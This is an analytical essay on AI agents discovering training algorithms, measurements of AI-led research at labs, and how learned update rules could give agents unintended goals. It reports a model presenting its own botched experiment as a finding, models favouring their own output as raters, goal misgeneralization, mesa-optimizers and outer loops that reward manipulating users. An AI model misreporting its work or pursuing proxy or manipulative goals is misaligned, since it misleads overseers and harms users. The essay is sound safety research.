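In the preference-optimization task, for instance, the original algorithm, DPO, produced a model that followed 42.4 percent of a set of instructions. The best submission raised this to 62.2 percent, closing about a third of the gap to 100 percent. Its score was 0.409.

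Across 290 attempts by six systems, the mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest mean, 0.250. In 124 attempts (43%), the score was below 0.1, meaning the agent left the repository worse than it found it or produced no usable model.

The distance from 1 is less informative than it looks. A perfect score in the programming task would require a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem in a hard benchmark, which no training algorithm is likely to achieve in 12 hours. Comparisons with the original algorithm are more useful. Six of the tasks involve training language models, and the last column counts how many of the 29 configurations (combinations of a model and a level of reasoning effort) beat the original:

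| Task | Original algorithm | Best submission | Configurations that beat the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on programming problems | 12.7% solved | 13.8% | 2 of 29 |
| Distillation from a larger model | 43.6% of maths problems solved | 44.9% | 5 of 29 |
| Reward model | 74.9 out of 100 | 77.1 | 8 of 29 |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | 42.4% of instructions followed | 62.2% | 22 of 29 |
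| Unlearning (making a model forget chosen data) | 0.887 on a score that combines forgetting and general ability | 1.03 | 24 of 29 |
| RL with GRPO on the puzzle Sokoban | 17.0% solved | 100% | 17 of 29 |

On the first three, the best of 29 attempts only slightly beat the original, and some of that lead could be due to chance. The agents did much better on preference optimization and unlearning, where most of them beat the hand-designed recipe.

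The agents that got perfect scores on Sokoban trained the model to imitate solutions to puzzles instead of finding a better RL rule. They saw that a program can compute the best move in any position, so they generated large numbers of solved puzzles as training data. The approach was sensible, and no search over RL update rules could have found it. But it works only where a solver is available, so it wouldn't help with most problems people use RL for. Without the Sokoban task, Claude Opus 5's average falls from 0.250 to about 0.205.

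Another agent redefined its task in a similar way. The repository's code removed 70 percent of a language model's weights in one pass, with no training afterwards, and the resulting model had a perplexity of 53.4 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). The agent changed the criterion for choosing which weights to remove and then retrained the remaining ones to imitate the original model, which lowered the perplexity to about 13. Its first attempt had scored 572, and it traced the fault to a step that overwrote the input to the first layer.

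Such cases were rare. Chi and colleagues had a separate language model sort the submitted changes into those that affect run settings, such as length or learning rate, and those that affect how the model learns, such as the loss, the update rule or the training data. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 changed only run settings. The other 122 scored better on average, at 0.226 against 0.126. The gap was smaller but remained when Sokoban was excluded, at 0.182 against 0.128.

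That difference doesn't prove that changing the learning algorithm causes better results, because the stronger systems changed it more often. Reasoning effort had a clearer effect. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8 to 64 percent, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the only ones with the lowest setting, the median number of evaluations per four-hour run rose from 4 to 16.

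Other work from 2026 also found agents making small adjustments. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch lets an agent edit anything in a short script that trains a small language model for five minutes at a time. According to Chi and colleagues, a controlled comparison found that the agent's edits were much like a search over settings, and that two classical tuning methods did better. On PostTrainBench, where agents further train a pre-trained language model, the biggest gains came from the choice of data and starting model, much as they did at DeepSeek.

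Research agents usually change less than they are allowed to. This gap may close quickly, because increasing reasoning effort alone narrowed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. *AI4AI-Bench* also has no human comparison, and an expert with four hours and one GPU might well have adjusted the learning rate too.

### Whether discoveries compound

Chi and colleagues argue that if AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, most of the acceleration will have to come from better training algorithms. Speeding up a routine soon runs into the limits of the chip, while a better update rule improves every later training run. This is a good reason to value new learning rules, but reusing a rule isn't enough to make gains compound. If a rule cuts the compute needed for every later run by 20 percent, developers save that compute each time, but the next rule may be no easier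 to find.

The search for DiscoRL's rule depended throughout on hand-designed methods. An advantage actor-critic method estimated how changes to an agent would affect its reward, V-trace corrected for experience the agent had collected with a slightly older policy, and Adam updated the weights of the meta-network. DeepMind kept the same outer loop when it went from Disco57 to Disco103, so the first rule did not help find the second.

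Researchers could test for compounding by replacing the actor-critic method in the outer loop with Disco103, and Adam with a learned optimizer such as Celo2. They would then check whether the new search reached Disco103's level on held-out games with fewer core-hours.

To illustrate what such a test would need to find, suppose a rule that took 122,880 core-hours to discover saves 20 percent of the computation in every 1,000-core-hour training run. Each run saves 200 core-hours, so the savings match the computation spent on the search after about 614 runs. A single run of 614,400 core-hours would save as much. A large developer could easily recover the computation on those terms, without any compounding.

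If the rule also reduces the computation needed for later searches by 20 percent, each of those searches saves 24,576 core-hours. Five of them together save as much computation as the first search used. Most of a rule's value therefore comes from ordinary training, unless the saving in later searches is large.

The size of later gains matters even more. In a second illustration, the first discovery makes training 1.5 times as efficient. On one path every later discovery brings another 50 percent, and on the other each gain is half the one before:

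| Discoveries so far | Steady gains of 50% | Gains of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 2.31 |
| Without end | No limit | 2.38 |

The two paths are identical after one discovery and differ by a factor of 1.2 after two, a gap that noise in RL experiments could easily hide. A single impressive rule is therefore compatible with either path.

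If each gain also reduces the computation needed for the next search by the same factor, each search on the steady path needs two thirds as much computation as the one before, and an endless series of discoveries uses only three times as much in total as the first search. On the shrinking path, every search needs at least 42 percent as much computation as the first, so total computation keeps growing while the gains disappear. Compounding would drive rapid progress only if discoveries stayed large and also reduced the computation needed for research.

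AlphaEvolve is one of the few AI systems to make a discovery that improved how such systems are trained. The discovery cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. It would take about 70 such gains to double training efficiency.

Some researchers are aiming for much more. Clune's company, Recursive, and Sakana's RSI (recursive self-improvement) Lab are trying to build AI that improves itself. The existence of these two groups is evidence only of what their founders and backers believe.

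Clune's university group and Sakana also published more direct evidence on compounding. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests the new versions and keeps an archive of them to build on. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a set of software-repair tasks rose from 20 to 50 percent. The gains were smaller in a control experiment where the original agent made all the modifications, which suggests that the agent had become better at improving agents.

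This is better evidence of compounding than anything DiscoRL offers, but it doesn't carry over easily to learning rules. The test measured how well the agent repaired software, a skill it also needs to rewrite its own code. A learning rule that trains better Atari players doesn't directly help the search for better rules. The language model inside the agent also stayed the same, and its abilities limited how much new code around it could improve the agent.

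### What laboratories measure

AI companies have a more practical interest in the question because their own models now do part of their research. Most published measurements are of how much work AI does and how fast it does it, and neither shows whether discoveries compound.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's models rated the work to produce this estimate, and people supervised Claude.

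Claude's share of the work is hard to convert into a speedup. As a rough illustration, if Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take 74 percent as long and go 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because people also use Claude for the work they lead, or lower, because Claude's part takes time and people have to check it.

Another piece of evidence is Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption is a strong one, because AI tends to make code so easy to write that people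 give little thought to whether anyone needs it.

Anthropic was more cautious. Its risk report for August described its research as significantly faster thanks to AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Both estimates could be right, because researchers who get twice as much done still have to share a limited number of chips and wait for experiments to run.

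Estimates differ on how much this waiting matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain Anthropic observed. Redwood puts the requirement at about fivefold. In a simple model where overall progress grows as a fixed power of the speed of research work, a fourfold gain raises progress by 30 percent under Anthropic's estimate and by about 80 percent under Redwood's.

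Outsiders have trouble checking any of these figures. METR examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very unsure how to combine it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies also track other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff, because benchmarks may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over.

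The measurements that come closest to testing discovery cover particular research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded on CORE-Bench about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved it 15 months later. In this benchmark, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results, which requires no new idea.

Two internal experiments at Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in one, Claude agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap on a research problem, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. In the other, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared the next step Claude proposed with the researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November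 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The first result shows that agents can outdo people on a problem with a clear score, and the search for a learning rule is usually that kind of problem.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research organization Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning a research project, analysing data and designing a chart. It marked the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

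Many of the failures were errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A research agent that makes this mistake while testing a learning rule could reject a good rule because of a bad setting, much as a faulty comparison can make an ordinary rule look good.

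In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The sample is small and comes from one organization, whose work has little to do with inventing training algorithms. But the reuse of ideas fits the results of using language models to search for optimizers and losses, which often stayed close to Adam, PPO or the starting code.

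Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This calls for some caution about Anthropic's 26 percent, since Anthropic's models did the rating, although they were judging who led the work rather than its quality. The bias matters more for agents that decide which of their own ideas to pursue. DiscoRL's outer loop avoided this bias because the games supplied the score. Research agents will need similarly independent tests wherever people can build them.

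## How a learned update rule could shape an agent's goals

A discovered rule can train agents to collect plenty of reward and still leave them with goals that nobody chose. An agent's goal here is what its behaviour reliably brings about, including in situations unlike its training. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call something similar the behavioural objective, and point out that the idea easily becomes empty, since even a bottle cap achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Including new situations makes the definition less empty because it separates agents that behave alike in training. If two agents have learned to reach the cheese in a maze and are then started from a different square, the one that memorized a route gets lost, while the one whose goal is the cheese finds another way to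 it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) calculated the probability that an agent was pursuing a goal. They compared how likely its path through a grid would be if it were heading for a particular square with how likely the path would be if it were following a policy with no goal. The probability was over 99.9 percent for a simulated agent that kept walking to where its target had been during training, and about 7 percent for one that had only memorized its moves and got stuck. An agent that walks competently to the wrong place is more worrying than one that gets stuck, because it can use its skill to do damage.

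### How reward enters the update

An agent's goals depend on the reward, the environments, the network and the update rule. The reward determines which outcomes training encourages, and the environments determine what else coincides with those outcomes. The network makes some patterns easier to learn than others. The update rule determines how these factors change the agent.

People can read a hand-designed rule and see how reward affects learning. A simple actor-critic rule changes an action's probability according to the score r + γV(s′) − V(s), so one more unit of reward raises the score by one unit. People can also see what else the rule favours, such as random behaviour, for which many of these rules include a bonus.

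In DiscoRL, the policy follows targets from the meta-network, which receives reward as only one of several inputs. The outer loop trained the meta-network to produce targets that led to high scores in the meta-training environments, but didn't require those targets to depend on reward alone.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a search produces a rule that scores actions by

score = reward + 0.5 × event,

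where the event is 1 if some signal occurs and 0 if it doesn't. In meta-training the signal usually came shortly before a reward, so agents that got credit for it learned sooner, and the outer loop kept the bonus. In a new environment, action A brings a reward of 1.0 and no event, while action B brings a reward of 0.6 and the event. The rule scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the agent learns to choose B. It gives up 0.4 of reward each time, although the reward function is correct.

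More training wouldn't help, because every update pushes the policy in the same direction. The agent might still predict the rewards accurately, because DiscoRL's agents learn their action values from a hand-written formula. It could value A at 1.0 and B at 0.6 while its policy, which follows the meta-network's target, kept choosing B.

However, a bonus like this would lower an agent's score wherever the event doesn't lead to reward. Disco57's high scores on ProcGen therefore limit how much harm such a bonus could be doing in those games. They are much weaker evidence about biases that don't lower scores in training and matter only afterwards.

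DiscoRL's meta-network also doesn't receive observations, so it can't directly favour coins or keys. It could only have a direct bias about something it does receive, like the end of an episode. Many games end when the player dies, so a rule could come to treat endings as bad. On a task that ends when the agent completes it, the agent might then put off finishing. A bias could also arise indirectly through the unlabelled predictions, which depend on the observations. Oh and colleagues (2025) found that these predictions respond to coming large rewards and to how random the policy will be. Nobody has shown that Disco103 has either kind of bias.

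DQNReg, a rule that Co-Reyes and colleagues found by evolving formulas, is only one line long, so we can calculate its bias. It is equivalent to DQN with 0.05 subtracted from the reward at every step. If an agent can reach a reward of 1 in 20 steps or a reward of 0.6 in 5 steps, and γ = 0.99, the two routes are worth 0.83 and 0.58 under DQN, so the agent takes the longer one. With the penalties, the values are −0.08 and 0.33, so an agent trained with DQNReg takes the shorter one. The DQNReg agent has a stronger preference for finishing quickly than the reward and the discount factor imply.

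### When a search chooses the reward

An outer loop may favour such extras for a good reason, which is that they help agents learn. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward an agent learns from and the quantity its designer cares about, which they called fitness. They defined the optimal reward function as

r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)],

where h is everything that happens to an agent that learns with reward r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The average runs over a set of environments. Nothing in the definition requires r* to resemble F.

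In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions with an ordinary Q-learning agent. The best one was:

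| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent received 0.04 less reward at every step if it was also thirsty, although thirst is not part of the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, because agents with too large a penalty drank so much that they seldom ate.

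In a second experiment, agents had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the food appeared only after 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes, so agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were ready when the food arrived. Anyone who watched only that first half would conclude that the agent's goal was to open boxes, and would have good grounds for this under the behavioural definition.

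These rewards are optimal for a particular learner with a limited life. An agent that could immediately work out the consequences of thirst would not need a penalty for it. Such a proxy builds knowledge about the environments into the learning process, and it works as long as the environments stay the same in the relevant respect.

Singh and colleagues searched by brute force, whereas Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used meta-gradients, much as DiscoRL's search did later. Their agents learned only from an intrinsic reward, which a recurrent network computed from the agent's entire history so far. The outer loop adjusted that network to maximize the task reward over the agent's lifetime, which spanned many episodes.

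The learned reward produced curiosity that no one had programmed. In a set of rooms with a hidden goal, it first encouraged agents to visit new places, then stopped doing so once they had found the goal. In another task, two objects swapped their values every 250 episodes, and the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap. This discouraged agents from going to the object that was still the best available, which made them quicker to switch when the swap came. That helped on the real schedule, but if the swap never came, the same reward would discourage a good choice.

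Zheng and colleagues found the learned reward using actor-critic agents, but it could also train Q-learning agents, agents whose movement controls were reversed, and agents with four additional moves. Policies from two other meta-learning methods did badly when the controls were reversed. Zheng and colleagues explain that, unlike a policy, which stores how to act, a reward stores what to aim for.

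A reward network and a policy-gradient formula together make up an update rule, so Zheng and colleagues' result is fairly direct evidence that a discovered rule can give preferences to agents that start from random weights. But their reward network received the agent's observations and could distinguish objects. DiscoRL's meta-network doesn't receive observations, so the preferences it could give agents are probably more abstract, such as a preference for early rewards or for keeping options open.

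People make the same kind of mistake when they write or train reward functions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that these functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. A designer who does this at least starts from beliefs that someone can question, while an outer loop relies only on correlations in the meta-training environments.

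### Incentives that an outer loop can expose

The outer loop can also change agents' behaviour by optimising over a longer time horizon than they do. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their results by changing the data they will receive later. For instance, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning about its readers or by making them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner does not respond to it.

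One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. These are the rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always brings ½ more immediate reward than cooperating. But an agent that always defects gets −½ per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so only the immediate reward counted and defecting was the best choice. The ordinary policy-gradient agents learned to defect.

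They then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents side by side. At intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth, then randomly alters the learning rates. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate under the same reward and discount factor as before.

A second test used a system that predicts two targets at every step. Raising one guess above 0.5 makes that guess worse but makes the other target easy to predict at the next step. If both targets have a variance of 1, guessing their mean of 0 gives a total average squared error of 2, while keeping one guess just above 0.5 lowers it to about 1.25. Systems trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this, but systems trained with the outer loop often did.

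This is partly because the outer loop compares agents over several steps and so gives credit for delayed effects. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a different outer loop, agents cooperated only if the new loop scored them over more than one step. Agents can also cooperate without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent without one kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, apparently because its current action usually matched its previous one and it failed to separate the effects of the two.

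In a simulated news service, recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner, and their readers' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster. This happened only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent, and below that the outer loop caused less change. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would influence readers, it shows what an outer loop does with such an influence, but not how strong the influence is in real life. They tried to prevent the manipulation by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier manipulation. This worked well in the two simple tests but failed in the news service.

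These results apply only partly to DiscoRL. Population-based training copies the agents' own parameters, so it can select a manipulative agent directly. DiscoRL's search passes on only the rule, which would have to produce the behaviour in each new agent. Atari games also reset, so an agent has little to gain from changing its environment across episodes. The risk would be greater if agents' actions had lasting effects on the meta-training environments, as they would on a population of real users.

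### When different goals earn the same reward

A rule can also influence an agent's goals without reducing its reward in training. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. In their best-known example, Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards only reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end.

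The result was not peculiar to one game:

- **Cheese in a maze.** After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, agents went to that corner wherever the cheese was.
- **Lines and gems.** Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89 percent of the time.
- **Keys and chests.** Only opening chests brought reward, and in training keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, agents went out of their way to collect ones they had no use for.

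Langosco and colleagues also found that the CoinRun agent's policy and value function had learned different things. The value function's predictions were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and the coin did not noticeably affect them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy moved the agent through it in all 114 cases, past the spot that the value function rated highest. A DiscoRL agent has a policy, a value function and two large sets of unlabelled predictions, and each of them could come to depend on a different cue.

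According to Langosco and colleagues, whether an agent learns a proxy goal depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning the solutions they tend towards when several fit the data. Their game experiments all used PPO, so they didn't test how much the algorithm contributes.

An invented example shows that it can be decisive. An agent scores a place by multiplying the strength of each feature there by a weight and adding up the results. All the weights start at zero. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end. The coin produces three features of strength 1, the right-hand end produces one of strength 2, and training continues until the place with both scores 1. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature's strength. Lion, apart from its shrinkage term, changes every weight by the same amount. If someone then moves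 the coin, the agents do this:

| Size of the weight changes | Score of the coin | Score of the right-hand end | The agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the feature | 0.43 | 0.57 | The right-hand end |
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.40 | The coin |

The reward, environment and network were identical, and both agents had perfect training scores, so an outer loop that scores rules by training reward cannot distinguish between the two rules. Equal steps aren't better in general, since different features could reverse the result.

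Better training environments can reduce the problem, as in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels reduced it greatly. The event bonus, however, would keep distorting an agent's choices even after training on levels where the event and the reward don't occur together. To remove the bonus, researchers would have to change the rule, for example by adding such levels to the meta-training environments.

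The training objective also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training for the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible policy. Suppose the coin is at the end in 99 of 100 levels. An agent that always runs to the end collects an average of 0.99 coins per level and one that seeks the coin collects 1, so a method that gets within 0.01 of the best average could settle on either. In the remaining level, the runner's regret is 1 and the coin-seeker's is 0, so minimizing worst-case regret rules out the runner. The paper proves a general version of this result. In grid-world experiments, methods that train on high-regret levels were also more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

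This is probably the closest evidence that changing the training method, while keeping the intended goal fixed, changes the goal an agent learns. But those methods choose different levels for the agent to train on, and a discovered update rule would have to change the learned goal without changing the levels.

A more capable update rule might not give an agent better goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a model of reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, a better model of the environment only makes the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. DiscoRL's benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence about the goals of agents trained with it.

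### Agents that carry out their own search

Hubinger and colleagues focused on the possibility that a training process such as gradient descent, which they call the base optimizer, might produce a network that itself searches for plans that score well on some internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective only has to produce good behaviour in training, so it could differ from the reward.

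In their example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons then behave identically, so training based only on behaviour can't distinguish them. In the worst case they describe, an agent understands its training objective and pursues it only as a means to another end.

A toy model in their paper suggests when agents might do their own search. Training supplies a total amount of optimization P, and an environment has N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Giving the agent the ability to do an amount x of search for itself uses up f(x) of the total. The optimization applied to each situation is then

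(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If P = 100 and we arbitrarily choose f(x) = x², the best x is N/2. For N = 2, search raises the total from 50 to 50.5, which is hardly worthwhile. For N = 10, it raises the total from 10 to 12.5, so more variety favours agents that search.

Learned rules don't fit neatly into this scheme. Hubinger and colleagues call a system that produces base optimizers a meta-optimizer, and they set that case aside. In their terms, DiscoRL's outer loop is a meta-optimizer and its rule is part of a base optimizer, so the rule is not an example of mesa-optimization. Each agent in DiscoRL's search trained in a single game, so only the rule was optimized across different games. The learned rule adds another place where a mismatch can arise. Its targets may differ from the reward, and an agent's internal objective, if it has one, may then differ from what those targets favour.

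Hubinger and colleagues' account of why proxies arise applies to learned rules. Caring directly about a distant objective requires a lot of reasoning. They imagine a child who wants only to spread its genes, and who must work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing 20 years later. Real children don't have to work this out, because evolution made stubbed toes hurt. A learned rule could likewise save each new agent some computation by favouring things that led to reward in meta-training. The more computation a rule saves, the more strongly a search will select for it.

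### Turner's argument and its critics

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training an agent with RL doesn't necessarily make it want reward, though people often assume it does. In the methods he was writing about, policy-gradient methods like PPO that don't use a model of the environment, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of recognizing rubbish, picking it up and binning it. A robot that later learns about the button has no particular reason to press it, because training hasn't strengthened a desire for button presses.

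Turner argues that when training selects agents for getting a lot of reward, it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red one, training also selects agents for reaching red objects.

His critics mainly object to how broadly he applies the argument. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum call for proofs or experiments on the question, cites the writer Gwern's objection that many RL algorithms do treat reward as the target. An agent that predicts the reward of possible plans and picks the highest is optimizing predicted reward by construction, and critics expect the most capable systems to plan. Other critics think the dispute confuses what the training algorithm optimizes with what the trained policy optimizes, which can differ.

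Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know about reward from their pre-training text and RL could strengthen those existing thoughts. He still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce reward-seeking spontaneously. In his view, a model that hard-codes the answers to a set of tests has found an unintended way to do its task, but this doesn't show that it values the reward signal.

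Turner's account seems to better describe agents like DiscoRL's, which choose actions without planning. But it assumes that reward determines which computations get stronger, as it does under PPO. In DiscoRL, the meta-network's targets determine this, and reward matters only as far as the network uses it. We can therefore infer less about the agent from its reward function than we could under PPO.

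The argument about selection also applies to the learning rule. The outer loop does maximize reward, by selecting rules for the reward their agents collect. By Turner's reasoning, it selects just as strongly for rules that promote anything that always accompanied reward in the meta-training environments. If his critics are right about planning agents, the rule would still matter because it would shape the predictions those agents plan with.

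### The missing experiment

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that replaces a hand-designed rule with a discovered one, keeps everything else the same, and compares the goals that agents acquire. They also do not appear to have tested whether hidden incentives emerge when an outer loop passes on only a rule, or whether Disco103's targets favour anything at the expense of reward.

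*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, which compares Disco103 and MAPPO on teams of agents, comes closest to testing how a learned update rule could shape an agent's goals. After long training on the navigation task, Disco103's agents completed it with unfamiliar partners 46 percent of the time if their training partner had learned from the same shared experience, and 56 percent of the time if it had learned from separate experience. Luo and Li attribute the difference to compromises over distance that agents settle into when they learn together, so the rule alone didn't determine what the agents did. However, the study measures conventions between partners, not what an agent pursues when two possible goals call for different actions. Disco103 and MAPPO also differ in their value functions, network sizes and use of past experience, so comparing them doesn't isolate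 the effect of the update rule.

A direct test would be to train agents on games where two cues coincide, as the coin and the end of the level did. One group would learn with Disco103 and another with a hand-designed actor-critic rule, using the same network, the same store of experience and equally careful tuning. Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* repository provides the Disco103 weights and code for training agents with them. Researchers would need new games, because Langosco and colleagues' games come from ProcGen, which was part of the search that produced Disco103.

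They would then freeze the agents, separate the cues and record which one each agent followed. The comparison should include only agents with similar training scores, since an agent that performs poorly may reach neither cue. It should also treat each agent, not each episode, as one data point, because all of an agent's episodes reflect a single training run. If the share of episodes in which an agent goes for the coin has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across agents, about 16 agents per rule would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point difference between rules.

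A difference would show that the choice of rule matters, but not that the rule had carried over a preference from meta-training. To test that, researchers could run the same search on two sets of environments, one where an event usually comes just before a reward and one where it occurs at random. The rule would have to receive information about the event, through an extra input if necessary. New agents would then learn with each frozen rule in a game where action A gives a reward of 1.0 and action B gives a smaller reward plus the event.

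By varying B's reward, the researchers could measure how much the event is worth to an agent. Unbiased agents should switch to B only when its reward reaches 1.0. If they switch at 0.5, the rule has made the event worth 0.5 to them, as in the hypothetical example. If both rules produce agents that switch at 1.0, the preference did not carry over, at least for that design and size of search. Continued training would be a further check, because an agent that had only confused the two cues should correct itself once it has seen them apart, while a biased rule would keep an agent choosing B.

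The computation needed is modest. *GREMLIN*'s search took about 616 GPU-hours, so five searches on each set of environments would take roughly 6,200, less than a fifth of the estimate for Rainbow's final experiments. *GREMLIN*'s agents trained for only 100,000 to 1 million steps before new ones replaced them, most for 250,000 or less. Such short training favours rules that bring quick progress. Under these conditions, a bonus for an early signal would be most useful to a search and easiest for researchers to find.

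## Inspecting and overseeing learned update rules

Tests on trained agents can reveal a bias in a learned rule without explaining it. Researchers have also examined the rules themselves, including DiscoRL, a much smaller rule related to PPO, and several learned optimizers. How well they understood a rule depended largely on how many inputs it had.

### What DiscoRL's predictions do

Oh and colleagues studied agents trained with Disco57 to find out what the unlabelled predictions, y and z, had come to represent. The predictions tended to rise shortly before large rewards and before changes in the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. They then trained separate networks to forecast such events from the policy, the value function or the unlabelled predictions. The networks given the unlabelled predictions forecast better, so those predictions contain information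 that the policy and the value function lack.

Because the predictions could contain information that the rule doesn't use, the researchers also tested the rule without them. Evidence of bootstrapping had already suggested that the rule uses this information. When the researchers set y and z to zero in the inputs from which the meta-network computes targets for y and z, agents did considerably worse. Agents did worse still when the researchers also removed those inputs from the computation of the policy target. The rule therefore uses the predictions to decide which actions to reinforce.

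The experiments don't show how the meta-network weighs a forecast of a large reward against a reward the agent has already received, or when it treats a forecast of higher entropy as favorable. The researchers also looked only for familiar quantities, rewards and entropy, and the 600 numbers could also encode much other information.

Luo intervened on a different part of Disco103, the memory that its slower network carries from one update to the next. On the larger version of Catch, agents scored 0.95 when Luo froze the memory after 400 updates and 0.79 when Luo reset it to zero after every update. Much of the memory's value therefore came from what it had stored in the first 400 updates.

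Luo also gave new agents a memory taken from another agent's training. The new agents' rewards were a thousandth of the normal size:

| Source of the memory | Memory free to change | Memory restored after every update |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with equally small rewards | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| An agent with rewards a million times larger | 0.53 | 0.02 |

The rule's weights were the same in all four cases, yet the agents' scores ranged from near-perfect to near-random. Auditors of Disco103 therefore have to test it with the memory it will have in use. Starting every agent with a blank memory is an easy precaution.

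### A learned rule small enough to draw

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, got much further with a much simpler rule. They kept PPO's framework and searched only for its penalty on large policy changes. In their version, the agent maximizes the average of

ρA − f(ρ, A),

where ρ and A are the probability ratio and the advantage, as in PPO's own formula, and f is the penalty. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units computed f. It had about 1,150 weights, roughly 650 times fewer than Disco103. An evolutionary search on a single simulated robot took two days on four GPUs, and the resulting rule, LPO, also beat PPO on most of the other robots tested.

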